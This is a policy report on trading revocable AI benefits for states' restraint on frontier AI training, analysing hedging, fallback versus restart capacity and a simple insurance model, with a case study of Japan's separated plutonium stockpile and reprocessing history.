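# Hedging and latent capability as a response to revocable AI benefits

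## Revocable AI benefits, hedging and latent capability

Under several proposals for the international control of advanced artificial intelligence, the states that lead in AI would give other states access to AI systems, to the chips that run them, or to part of the money the systems earn. In return, the other states would not develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI themselves, or would keep their development below an agreed limit. The provider is the state or group of states that supplies the benefits, the recipient is the state that receives them, and restraint is the recipient's promise.

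Most of the benefits a provider can offer are revocable, meaning the provider can stop them after they have begun. This gives the recipient a reason to keep its promise, since breaking it could lead to a punitive cutoff. But a recipient that keeps its promise could still face an arbitrary cutoff because of a mistake, a change in the provider's policy, or an unrelated dispute between the two governments. A government that fears an arbitrary cutoff has reason to keep engineers, chips and data centers of its own, and it would need much the same things to break its promise. Scholars of nuclear weapons, who know this problem well, use the term "latent capability" for the means to build something a state has not built, and "hedging" for deliberately keeping an option open as insurance while not using it.

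### What the provider offers, and for what

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible benefits into three kinds. A provider can share the resources for developing AI: compute (chips, data centers and electricity), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. It can share access to finished systems through an application, through a programming interface that passes requests to a model on the supplier's machines, or by publishing the model so that others can run it themselves. Or it can share money, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

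Dennis and colleagues write mainly about poorer countries and their development, and restraint is only one of several purposes they consider. But they do describe the bargain, in which providers could make access conditional on joining agreements to limit the risks of AI, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" program promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to contain its dangers. A state that expects to lose a race to frontier AI might gain more by cutting its own investment and taking a share of the leader's benefits, but only if it believes the leader's promise. Dennis and colleagues also note that in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and laggard, which draws the laggard into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. By that reasoning, sharing a finished service is safer than sharing what a state would need to build a rival one.

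*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the restraint exactly. Under this draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI far smarter than humans. The draft measures AI development by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, the process of building a model, as distinct from inference, which is running the finished model for its users. The coalition would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. By the paper's figures, the ceiling is below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The coalition could offer other states security and access to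 AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and keep economic sanctions in reserve.

The United States and China would have reason to reward restraint elsewhere because other developers could catch up while the two countries paused. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause would last until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

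No agreement that trades restraint on frontier AI for benefits appears to be in force as of December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for their draft agreement did not yet exist. Evidence on how a recipient would behave under such an agreement therefore has to come from nuclear history, formal models, and AI cutoffs where the recipient had not promised restraint.

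### How fast a provider can withdraw each benefit

Providers retain much more control over some benefits than others. The times below are rough estimates based on how each benefit works, not on measured cases.

| Benefit | How the provider withdraws it | How soon it bites | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models and rented cloud compute | Closes the accounts | Hours | Its own data and staff |
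| Money | Skips the next payment | Weeks to a year | Whatever it has bought or saved |
| Chips in the recipient's own data centers | Ends sales, repairs and software support | Months to years | The installed chips, until they fail or fall behind |
| Model weights on the recipient's own hardware | Cannot recall them, only withhold newer models | When the old model is no longer good enough | A working model |

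Hosted access is the easiest benefit to revoke because the model never leaves the supplier's machines. Companies already control this access by country. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and a few other states in January 2025. Suppliers can also adjust or withdraw cloud compute as needed, which Dennis and colleagues consider an advantage.

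Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and no supplier can switch it off. Dennis and colleagues mention this as a danger, because capabilities that have spread this way are practically impossible to recall if a safety problem turns up. The same fact reassures a recipient who is worried about being cut off.

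The ranking applies to each benefit separately, but few benefits are of much use alone. To use a model's weights, a country also needs chips and people who can run them. A state that holds a model outright but operates it on rented machines can still lose the ability to run it within hours if the owner of the machines cuts off access.

Changes to the chips could also move a benefit up or down the list. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed and block computations that broke agreed rules. In one configuration, the chip needs an operating license that is renewed regularly. If the issuer refuses to renew it, the chip stops working, so hardware in the recipient's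 own building becomes almost as revocable as an online account.

The same processor could instead make access permanent. Aarne and Petrie describe a provider placing a model on other states' chips "such that the sharing could not be retracted". The recipient could use the model in full privacy but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards. At present a provider must choose between hosted access, which it controls completely, and handing over the weights, which the recipient can then alter freely. Sealed but permanent sharing would be a new option, and it would prevent arbitrary cutoffs for that one model.

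They also suggest arrangements in between. The chips could always permit certain workloads, such as running models that inspectors have found safe. Or a license could be valid if any one of several major states signed it, so a recipient's chips would stop working only if all of them refused. This would reassure recipients, but it would also weaken punishment, because a state that cheated would need only one willing signatory to keep its chips running. All of this is still only a proposal, and Aarne and Petrie expect that rival states would not trust it without international oversight of chip production.

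A provider that can cut off AI benefits has leverage, the power to influence the recipient's conduct, and it can use that leverage on matters beyond the promise about AI. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a provider could use benefits to coerce. It could impose new controls on technology that trade would have spread anyway, then offer to ease them in exchange for an agreement that mainly preserves its own lead. Or it could share generously, wait until the recipient's economy and public services depended on its models, and then threaten to revoke access unless the recipient adopted a policy the recipient disliked. A recipient that had planned around the benefits could be more vulnerable after a sudden withdrawal than it was before the deal. Recipients may also doubt that rich countries will share as promised. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign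 aid, 0.7% of national income, in 2023. Although the target is not a treaty obligation, Dennis and colleagues expect potential recipients to conclude from this record that promises to share AI benefits may not be kept.

### Latent capability, hedging and intent

Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, defines nuclear latency as how quickly a state could develop a nuclear weapon from its current level of technology if it chose to. Sagan distinguishes this from self-sufficiency, meaning whether a state could eventually build a weapon entirely without foreign help. Scholars who treated the two as the same counted chemical engineers, power stations and car factories, but paid too little attention to highly enriched uranium and plutonium, without which nobody can make a bomb. In one such dataset, Trinidad and Tobago had more latent capability in 2001 than North Korea, which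 tested a weapon five years later.

Compute is probably AI's counterpart to plutonium. Scher and colleagues think their agreement is verifiable because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A country with many good programmers but few chips has less latent capability than its number of programmers would suggest. The analogy is imperfect because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the same amount of training compute yields a more capable model as algorithms and data improve. A fixed stock of chips therefore represents a growing latent capability, and their draft restricts some AI research for this reason.

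Latency is hard to quantify even in the nuclear case. A team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated in 1977 that nine states, including Japan, had the material to build a weapon within a year. Robert Harney and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a prototype enrichment plant already in place would need 216 weeks. The different starting points explain some of the gap. Sagan objects that both teams extrapolated from American experience and neglected politics: how urgently leaders want the weapon, and whether their bureaucracies can deliver it. He doubts that any general measure of latency is possible.

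Hedging is a policy, whereas latent capability is a condition that a state may have without ever having wanted it. Ariel Levite, a former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, established the idea of hedging in the nuclear literature. Levite's 2002–03 article *Never Say Never Again* set out to explain why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s never appeared. It identified hedging as a national strategy "lying between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback", in which a state keeps the ability to build a nuclear weapon without building one. Levite gave most of the credit for the world's restraint to a political climate that the United States had created, and warned that some of the restrained states might yet change their minds.

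Some latent capability is unavoidable. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* points out that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon from people's minds, and that building one a second time would be vastly easier than the first. The same must hold for AI researchers who have trained a frontier model. An agreement can limit what a recipient keeps ready, but it cannot make researchers forget what they know.

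The 1977 list is a good reason not to infer intent from capability. The nine states within a year of a bomb were Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Only South Africa went on to build weapons, six of them, which it later dismantled. Pakistan, which has the bomb today, was in the group that Wohlstetter's team placed four years away, and North Korea was in neither group. The other eight governments may still have wanted a weapon. Sagan calls the study a kind of self-denying prophecy, because the alarm it caused helped bring about tighter controls, which may partly explain their restraint.

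Levite (2019) argues in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* that intelligence analysts and academics did not seriously consider other motives for activity that looked like weapons work, and so attributed a wish for weapons to states that had little or none. Sagan, following the scholar Itty Abraham, adds that a government may not have made up its mind, in which case outsiders are searching for a hidden decision that nobody has made. Intent should be even harder to infer with AI, because a national data center and a university department full of machine-learning researchers have so many ordinary uses. A provider that sees them learns something about the recipient's capabilities but rather little about how it will use them.

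### Fallback capacity and restart capacity

A recipient that wants insurance can insure two different things, and it helps to keep them apart.

A state may want its AI services to keep running after a cutoff. For that it needs fallback capacity, which means enough chips under its own control to run models for the users who matter most, a model that no supplier can switch off, and people who can operate both. This capacity is for inference, so a state could have plenty of it without ever having trained a large model.

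A recipient may instead want to be able to begin or resume frontier development if the bargain collapses. This requires restart capacity, which includes large clusters of chips suited to training, data, and above all skilled researchers who have stayed in practice. Keeping this capacity is the AI equivalent of nuclear hedging, and it is much closer to what the recipient promised not to do. Moving from latent capability to the forbidden activity, secretly or openly, is called breakout.

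In principle, an agreement can allow fallback capacity while restricting restart capacity. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in monitored facilities, where approved uses could continue.

The same hardware can keep services running after a cutoff and train a forbidden model. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps half that in practice, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the forbidden threshold, needs about 23,000 chip-days. Sixteen chips would take about four years. A thousand chips, which would not be an extravagant reserve for a government that wants its public services to survive a cutoff, could do it in a little over three weeks. Catching up with the leading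 systems could take far longer, but a recipient that acquired a thousand chips purely to protect its services could still alarm its provider.

Fallback capacity can also weaken a provider's leverage, even if the recipient does not plan a breakout. A recipient that can keep its services running has less to fear from an arbitrary cutoff, and equally less to fear from a punitive one. The provider made the benefits revocable so that recipients would keep their promise of restraint. But if revocability drives recipients to build the means to do without the provider, or to restart what they gave up, it is unclear whether conditional benefits strengthen restraint or undermine it.

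## When insurance against a cutoff is worth its cost

Keeping chips, engineers and a usable model in reserve costs money every year, and in most years the reserve goes unused. Whether a recipient should pay for it depends on how likely an arbitrary cutoff is and how much damage it would do. Economists have long studied a similar choice in trade, where a country that adapts its economy to a powerful partner gains from the exchange but becomes easier to pressure.

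### Hold-up and trade dependence

In 1976 the United States and Mexico discussed building a natural gas pipeline that could have benefited both. Mexico feared that once the pipeline existed, the United States could threaten to buy less gas, or even seize the pipeline, unless Mexico made political concessions. The two governments failed to agree at the time. Carnegie (2015), in *Bilateral Agreements and State Similarity*, presents this as a hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that pays off only if a relationship continues, and the other can then demand new concessions for continuing it. A party that expects this may refuse to invest, and both sides then lose what they would have gained.

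Carnegie argues that weak states have the most to fear when dealing with strong ones, because the strong state depends less on the arrangement and is hard to threaten in return. International institutions appear to help. Carnegie's earlier article *States Held Hostage* (2014) finds that the World Trade Organization increased trade most between politically dissimilar states, and that membership increased fixed investment. We would expect both results if fear of hold-up had been keeping investment down.

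A right to cancel can make hold-up worse. The free trade agreement that Canada and the United States debated in 1988 let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and some Canadians thought this made it safe to sign. Marjorie Bowker, a retired judge who campaigned against the agreement, replied that the United States could use the clause too. Once Canadian factories had retooled for the American market, the United States could threaten to withdraw whenever it wanted a concession.

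McLaren (1994) models this argument in *Size, Sunk Costs, and Judge Bowker's Objection to Free Trade*. Workers in a small country must choose an industry before the two governments settle their trade policy, and they cannot switch afterward. If they expect a deal, they crowd into export industries, and their country then needs the deal so badly that it has little bargaining power. Under some conditions it ends up worse off than if everyone had expected a trade war, and even worse off than with no trade at all. McLaren concludes that the small country may benefit if it subsidizes import-competing industries before the talks begin. A reply, *A note on bilateral trade agreements in the presence of irreversible investment*, finds an outcome in which the small country specializes only partly and does better than it would by cutting itself off from trade.

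Accepting AI benefits also involves investments that are slow to undo. A recipient rebuilds its hospitals and tax offices around the provider's models, and its own developers leave for other work. In McLaren's model, the ordinary gains from trade outweigh the loss of bargaining power only if the two economies are different enough and consumers can readily substitute one good for another. By analogy, a country with no AI industry could gain a great deal from access, while one close to the frontier might gain less and give up more.

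The idea that trade dependence is a source of power goes back at least to *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), by the economist Albert Hirschman. The book examined how Nazi Germany traded with smaller countries before the war. In McLaren's summary, Germany deliberately came to dominate their trade so that they would have to make concessions when it demanded them. Bulgaria's tobacco, for instance, went largely to Germany and had few other buyers. McLaren objects that Hirschman never acknowledged the role of sunk costs. If Bulgarian growers could have switched crops or customers cheaply, Germany would have had little power over them.

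According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Hirschman held that a country's dependence on a trading relationship is determined by how well it could find other buyers and sellers if the relationship ended, although he and most of his successors measured the volume of trade instead. The distinction matters for AI because a government that spends $10 billion a year on a foreign model may depend on it very little if a slightly worse one is available the next day.

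A recipient can benefit from insurance even if no cutoff ever happens, because insurance can reduce what it concedes under pressure. In the bargaining model of *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026), a country under pressure in a trade crisis makes a concession worth half the difference between the two sides' losses. If an AI cutoff would cost the recipient $40 billion and the provider $4 billion, the recipient would concede $18 billion. With a reserve that halved the recipient's loss, it would concede only $8 billion.

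The same formula suggests that a recipient can also insure itself by making a cutoff more damaging to the provider. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, notes that "middle powers" such as Japan, India and Canada depend on the great powers' policies for access to compute and advanced models. If the great powers restrict that access to trusted partners, Leicht expects middle powers to need a place in a great power's supply chains or alliances that makes cutting them off too damaging to that power. This protection does not require a stock of chips that could train a forbidden model. But it would also protect a violator, since a provider deterred from an arbitrary cutoff would probably be deterred from a punitive one too.

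### Why states acting alone insure too much

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, analyze what happens when every target of economic pressure anticipates it. In their model, a hegemon is a dominant country that controls something other countries want to buy. The main example is American financial services, such as payment systems. Other governments first set taxes and subsidies for their own firms. The hegemon then makes demands of those firms and cuts off any that refuse. A firm complies as long as it would lose less by complying than by being cut off. Clayton and colleagues call this limit the participation constraint.

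Suppose a foreign bank would earn 100 with the American payment system and 70 with a domestic one. The United States can demand up to 30, and in the model it takes all 30, which leaves the bank with 70 whether it complies or not. The bank's government therefore has no reason to make the American system more useful to the bank, but it has good reason to improve the domestic one. If the bank could earn 85 with the domestic system, the United States could take only 15.

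In the simplest version of the model, each government does best by banning the American payment network and subsidizing its own. The hegemon will take all the gains from the American network anyway, and because a payment system becomes more useful as more people use it, any business that goes through the American network leaves the domestic one smaller and less useful. Each departure also makes the American network less useful to the countries still on it, which encourages them to leave too, and no government takes that harm to others into account. Clayton and colleagues call this process a "fragmentation doom loop". In this version of the model, every country ends up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others.

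They describe total withdrawal as an extreme result. In their general model, governments still move away from the hegemon, but not necessarily completely. They also find that a targeted country's government should do nothing if its policies cannot affect prices or economies of scale, because it then cannot improve its firms' alternatives.

The hegemon also loses when countries leave its system, because it then has no power over them. In the model, it can do better by promising in advance to take only a small, fixed share of what foreign firms earn with access to its system. If the share is 10%, the bank in the example pays 10 and keeps 90, so its government no longer has reason to ban the American system. The hegemon collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues see international organizations such as the World Trade Organization as one way for a powerful country to make such a promise,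 even if the rules bind nobody else. But the hegemon may struggle to make other countries believe it. Clayton and colleagues suggest that powerful governments may have become less committed to the old rules, and point to the greater use of economic threats by China under Xi and the United States under Trump.

Clayton and colleagues name information technology, along with finance, as an industry with strong economies of scale. Training a frontier model costs about the same however many people use it, so a provider with more customers can charge each of them less. But the doom loop is probably weaker in AI than in payments. A bank needs other banks on its network, whereas a Portuguese hospital using a hosted model is not much worse off if hospitals in Chile stop using it.

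Clayton and colleagues' finding about market share may be more relevant. A hegemon's power grows disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. A country that gets 95% of some input from the hegemon is far more exposed than one that gets 85%, because the extra 10% from other suppliers gives the second country a workable alternative. They conclude that countries could gain much of the security they want from modest diversification. A small reserve might therefore remove much of the danger for a recipient of AI benefits, which would weaken the position of a provider that relies on the threat of a cutoff to enforce restraint.

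A government may also have to arrange the reserve itself. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, a follow-up by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), considers American pressure on a small European country to give up Huawei's technology. Each firm that gives it up weighs only its own cost and ignores that the technology then becomes less attractive to other firms. Similarly, companies could each choose the best foreign AI model and leave a domestic supplier without the customers it needs to survive.

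### A condition for hedging

An AI bargain differs from the coercion in these models because the provider states its main demand, restraint, at the outset. The model below, which is original to this report, illustrates that case with invented figures for one provider and one recipient.

Let p be the chance of an arbitrary cutoff in any year, and L the loss it would cause. Insurance costs c a year and avoids a share r of that loss. On average it saves p·r·L a year, so a recipient that intends to keep its promise should buy it if

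p·r·L > c.

Now let G be what the recipient would gain from breakout, and q the chance that the provider detects the breakout and responds with a punitive cutoff. The expected penalty is q·L, so an uninsured recipient keeps its promise if

G < q·L.

Since a reserve softens a punitive cutoff too, an insured recipient keeps its promise only if

G < q·(1−r)·L.

Suppose a recipient would lose $40 billion in a cutoff, and insurance costing $0.8 billion a year would halve that loss. The insurance saves $20 billion if an arbitrary cutoff happens, so it is worth buying once the yearly chance of one exceeds 4%. Breakout would gain the recipient $12 billion, with a 50% chance of being detected and cut off. Insurance lowers the expected penalty for breakout from $20 billion, which is more than the gain, to $10 billion, which is less. This gives the government a reason to cheat even if it bought the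 insurance with no thought of doing so.

Larger benefits change the result. If a cutoff would cost the recipient $60 billion, it has more to protect, so it insures at a lower yearly chance of a cutoff, above about 2.7%. The expected penalty is still $15 billion after insurance, so restraint holds. But if the reserve also makes breakout easier, raising the gain to $16 billion, restraint fails again.

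| Case (billions of dollars) | Insurance pays if p exceeds | Penalty without insurance | Penalty with insurance | Gain from breakout when insured | Restraint with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 40 | 4% | 20 | 10 | 12 | Fails |
| L = 60 | 2.7% | 30 | 15 | 12 | Holds |
| L = 60, and the reserve helps breakout | 2.7% | 30 | 15 | 16 | Fails |

Hedging and restraint are therefore compatible up to a point. If insurance does not affect G, restraint survives as long as the insurance avoids less than 1 − G/(q·L) of the loss. That limit is 40% when L is $40 billion and 60% when L is $60 billion. If insurance avoids half the loss, restraint survives only when the benefits are worth more than $48 billion.

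The contents of a reserve matter as well as its size, because some reserves can also help breakout. Even if fallback capacity and restart capacity softened a cutoff equally well, fallback capacity would mostly affect r, while restart capacity could also raise G a lot.

### Making arbitrary cutoffs rarer

The chance of an arbitrary cutoff, p, appears in the condition for buying insurance but in neither condition for restraint. Arbitrary cutoffs give compliant states a reason to hedge. A provider can make them rarer without losing leverage, because the threat of punitive cutoffs still deters states from breaking their promises. In the $40 billion case, reducing p from 5% to 3% removes a compliant recipient's reason to insure and leaves the penalty for breakout at $20 billion.

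Reducing p should also strengthen deterrence a little, because a recipient that could lose its benefits through no fault of its own has less to lose by cheating. If the two risks are independent, breakout adds q·(1−p)·L to the expected loss, slightly less than q·L. At p = 5%, the penalty in the $40 billion case is $19 billion rather than $20 billion. The effect is small in a single year, but a recipient that expects an arbitrary cutoff eventually will also value future benefits less.

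A provider could reduce p by promising not to use AI access in trade disputes, by giving notice before a cutoff, or by requiring an independent panel to confirm a violation first. These safeguards might also let some violators escape, which would reduce q. The provider can accept some reduction in q, because an uninsured recipient with $40 billion at stake keeps its promise as long as the chance of detection and punishment is above 30%. A panel that lowered p from 5% to 3% and q from 50% to 40% would leave the expected penalty at $16 billion, still above the $12 billion gain.

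This argument has a serious gap because its conditions describe a recipient that buys insurance in good faith and considers breakout later, but a government could plan both together. In the $40 billion case, breakout with insurance gains $12 billion against an expected penalty of $10 billion, which leaves $2 billion to pay for the reserve. The reserve costs $0.8 billion a year, so the plan is profitable if the government needs it for no more than two years, even if the chance of an arbitrary cutoff is zero. Reducing p therefore removes the good-faith reason to hedge, but a government planning breakout could still profit from buying the reserve.

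To deter a recipient that plans ahead, the provider needs a higher chance of detection or a penalty that the reserve does not reduce. In the $40 billion case, a detection chance above 60% would be enough. Economic sanctions, which the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for, would also be enough if they cost the violator more than $4 billion on top of the AI cutoff.

The model leaves out a good deal:

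- It treats governments as indifferent to risk, although a government might pay well above the average saving to avoid the collapse of its public services.
- It assumes that a provider which detects breakout always carries out the cutoff, whatever the cost to itself.
- It omits the concessions a recipient might make under threat, which give it another reason to insure.
- It puts a dollar value on breakout. A government that expected frontier AI to bring military dominance might accept almost any commercial loss, while one that thought the technology might kill its own citizens could see no gain in building it.

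### Hedging and suspicion

So far p has been a fixed number, but a recipient's own behavior can change it. A provider that sees a recipient expanding its data centers and retaining model developers may be quicker to treat an ambiguous report as a violation, or more willing to restrict access as a precaution. If the recipient was keeping its promise, either response produces an arbitrary cutoff. Hedging can therefore raise p, which makes hedging more worthwhile.

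Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, describe a harsher version of this loop between rivals. In their model, an adversary's growing AI power leads a country to add chips, electricity and skilled workers, and the adversary may then try to damage or block that expansion. They have diagrammed the model's causes and effects but have not yet simulated it. The loop should be weaker between a provider and a recipient that have signed an agreement and want it to last, but it can occur even if neither government has hostile intentions.

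In the $40 billion case, suppose the yearly chance of an arbitrary cutoff is 3% if the recipient has no visible reserve and 5% if it has one. Without a reserve, the recipient's expected loss is $1.2 billion a year. With one, it is $1 billion plus the $0.8 billion cost of the reserve. A recipient that foresees the provider's reaction will go without a reserve and remain exposed to a cutoff.

But suppose an unrelated dispute briefly raises the risk of a cutoff to 8%, and the recipient builds a reserve. When the dispute ends, the provider is still suspicious and the risk settles at 5%. If giving up the reserve would restore trust at once, the recipient should give it up. If the suspicion would last anyway, perhaps because the recipient's engineers would still know how to rebuild it, then giving up the reserve means an expected loss of $2 billion a year, compared with $1.8 billion for keeping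 it. The recipient therefore keeps the reserve, and the provider still sees that the recipient could break its promise.

The two governments could avoid some of this by agreeing on a permitted reserve before anyone builds it. The provider would then have less reason to treat the data centers as a warning sign, and inspections could raise the chance of detecting misuse. The reserve would still soften a punitive cutoff, so the agreement would have to limit its size. The agreement would work best if negotiated early, since a recipient that asks for a reserve during a dispute will look much like it is preparing to leave.

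## Japan's plutonium stockpile and what it insures against

Japan owns enough separated plutonium for thousands of nuclear weapons but has never built one. It is probably the closest historical case to a recipient that keeps a large reserve in full view of its provider. The United States supplied Japan with enriched uranium on conditions and has promised to defend it, with American nuclear weapons if necessary. Japan promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons. Scholars and governments have argued for decades about whether the plutonium is insurance against losing American protection or a leftover from a failed energy policy.

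### How reprocessing shortens the path to a weapon

Reactor fuel is mostly uranium-238, some of which absorbs neutrons in the reactor and turns into plutonium. By the time operators remove the fuel, about 1% of it is plutonium. A bomb maker cannot use this plutonium while it is still in the spent fuel, because the fuel is so radioactive that standing unshielded next to a freshly removed assembly would be fatal within minutes.

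Reprocessing extracts the plutonium. Remote-controlled machines chop up the fuel rods and dissolve them in hot nitric acid. An organic solvent draws out the uranium and plutonium, leaving nearly all the radioactive waste in the acid, and another step then separates the plutonium from the uranium. Technicians can handle the product in sealed glove boxes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, estimates that a state with the right facilities would need one to three months to turn plutonium in spent fuel into the metal parts of a bomb, one to three weeks for separated plutonium oxide, and seven to ten days for plutonium metal. A state without a reprocessing plant would have to build one before it could use spent fuel, so a stock of separated plutonium can save it years.

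The IAEA counts plutonium in "significant quantities" of 8 kg, the amount above which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. Japan's unfinished reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would separate about 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year from 800 tonnes of spent fuel, according to an official calculation cited in *基調報告* (2026), the keynote report of the Japanese anti-nuclear group Gensuikin. That is roughly one significant quantity per tonne of fuel.

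Japanese plants mix the plutonium with an equal weight of uranium before it leaves the process, which makes it less convenient for weapons. This adds little delay, because the two metals are easy to separate again. The IAEA estimates that converting the mixture into weapon components would take one to three weeks, the same range it gives for pure plutonium oxide.

### The stock in 2026

At the end of 2025, Japan owned 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium (Cabinet Office of Japan, *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan*, 2026). More than three-quarters of it was in Britain and France, where reprocessing companies had separated it from Japanese spent fuel.

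| Where it is | Tonnes, end of 2025 | Significant quantities (8 kg each) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.9 | about 1,240 |
| Britain | 21.7 | about 2,710 |
| France | 12.8 | about 1,600 |
| Total | 44.4 | about 5,550 |

Of the 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 3.8 were at reprocessing plants (mostly as powder), 3.9 at a fuel fabrication plant, and 2.2 in fresh fuel at reactors and laboratories. Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium in 2025, but the amount in the country rose by 1.3 tonnes because Kansai Electric Power brought finished fuel back from France for its Takahama power station.

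The Cabinet Office also lists holdings in the countries that publish figures under the same IAEA guidelines. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, which, like Japan, have no nuclear weapons, had almost no separated plutonium on their territory at the end of 2024.

### From fuel independence to a surplus

*Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard 2022) traces plutonium recycling back to the start of Japan's nuclear program in 1955. Japan had little fuel of its own, and it still depends heavily on imports. In 2019, fossil fuels supplied 87% of its energy, and it imported about 90% of those fuels. Its planners hoped to build fast breeder reactors, which turn uranium-238 into more plutonium than they consume. With enough breeders and plants to reprocess their fuel, Japan could have drawn power for a very long time from uranium it had already imported.

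Japan had a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai nearly ready to run in 1977. But the uranium in its spent fuel came largely from the United States, and under the two countries' 1968 agreement Japan could not reprocess that fuel until Washington agreed that inspectors could safeguard the work. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a civilian program, and President Jimmy Carter's administration, which wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere, objected to the plant. After months of talks, the two governments agreed in September 1977 that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years. Japan put off building a facility to produce pure plutonium oxide and later began mixing the plutonium with uranium.

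The dispute must have looked to Japanese officials much like an arbitrary cutoff. Samuels and Schoff (2013), in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, note that Japan ratified the NPT in 1976 only after the United States gave it much greater latitude to handle and reprocess fuel. A year later a new American president tried to stop a plant that Japan had built under the old policy, although nobody had accused Japan of breaking its promise.

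A new agreement, in force from July 1988, removed most of that uncertainty. The United States consented in advance, for thirty years, to reprocessing and plutonium use at approved facilities, so Japan no longer had to ask each time. The United States kept the right to suspend its consent in exceptional cases and to demand the return of nuclear material if Japan broke its non-proliferation commitments. When the thirty years ran out in July 2018, neither government chose to end or renegotiate the agreement, so it continued automatically. Either side can now end it on six months' notice.

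By 1988 Japanese utilities had also signed large contracts for reprocessing in Britain and France, because they expected breeder reactors to need the plutonium. The prototype breeder, Monju, started up in 1994 and leaked sodium coolant in December 1995. It did not restart until 2010, and within months a piece of refueling equipment fell into the reactor vessel. In 2016 the government decided to scrap Monju, which had run for about 250 days in total. Joyo, a smaller experimental fast reactor that generates no electricity, is also shut down. In April 2026 its operator postponed the restart for a second time, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* (2026).

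That left the utilities with plutonium and no breeder reactors. They planned to use it in ordinary reactors as mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. But a British supplier falsified quality records for some of the fuel in 1999, local opposition grew, and no commercial reactor began using MOX until 2009. Two years later, the Fukushima accident led to the shutdown of most reactors in Japan. Britain then closed the plant that was supposed to make fuel from much of the Japanese plutonium stored there, which is one reason the amount in Britain barely changes from year to year.

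Rokkasho was meant to replace the Tokai plant, which its operator decided in 2014 to scrap because it could not easily meet the safety rules adopted after Fukushima (Japan Times, 2018). Construction at Rokkasho began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997. Its owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel, has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). In May 2026 the official deadline was still March 2027, but the governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant is located, said completion "will definitely be delayed" again. Japan therefore has no working reprocessing plant as of December 2026.

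In July 2018, two weeks after the agreement with the United States was automatically extended, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission pledged to reduce the plutonium stockpile. The stockpile was about 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017, a figure Gensuikin treats as the ceiling. It had fallen to 45.7 tonnes by the end of 2018, according to the Japan Times (2019), and has fallen only 1.3 tonnes further in the seven years since.

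The stock could soon grow again. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects 43.7 tonnes in March 2027, 43.6 tonnes a year later, and as much as 45.0 tonnes in March 2029 if Rokkasho starts on time. The plant's operator plans to produce 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year by fiscal year 2030, according to *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026). Before 2029, the Commission expects only Takahama to consume plutonium, at about 0.7 tonnes a year, with none consumed in the last of the three forecast years. Unless more reactors start using MOX, a working Rokkasho would bring Japan's stock back to the ceiling within about a year of reaching its planned output. The Commission accepts a temporary rise because turning new plutonium into fuel and delivering it takes about four years.

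### The case for calling it a hedge

In 1969 officials at Japan's foreign ministry wrote in a secret policy paper that Japan would "keep the economic and technical potential for the production of nuclear weapons", whether or not it joined the NPT. They added that Japan should make sure nobody interfered with this. The newspaper *Mainichi* revealed the paper in 1994. Samuels and Schoff treat it as important evidence that Japan hedges, and Levite called Japan the most salient example of hedging to date.

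The paper shows that some senior officials wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, but it was a planning document, not backed by a cabinet decision. Japan had made plutonium recycling a goal more than a decade earlier, so the wish for a hedge cannot have started the program, although it may have made officials more reluctant to end it.

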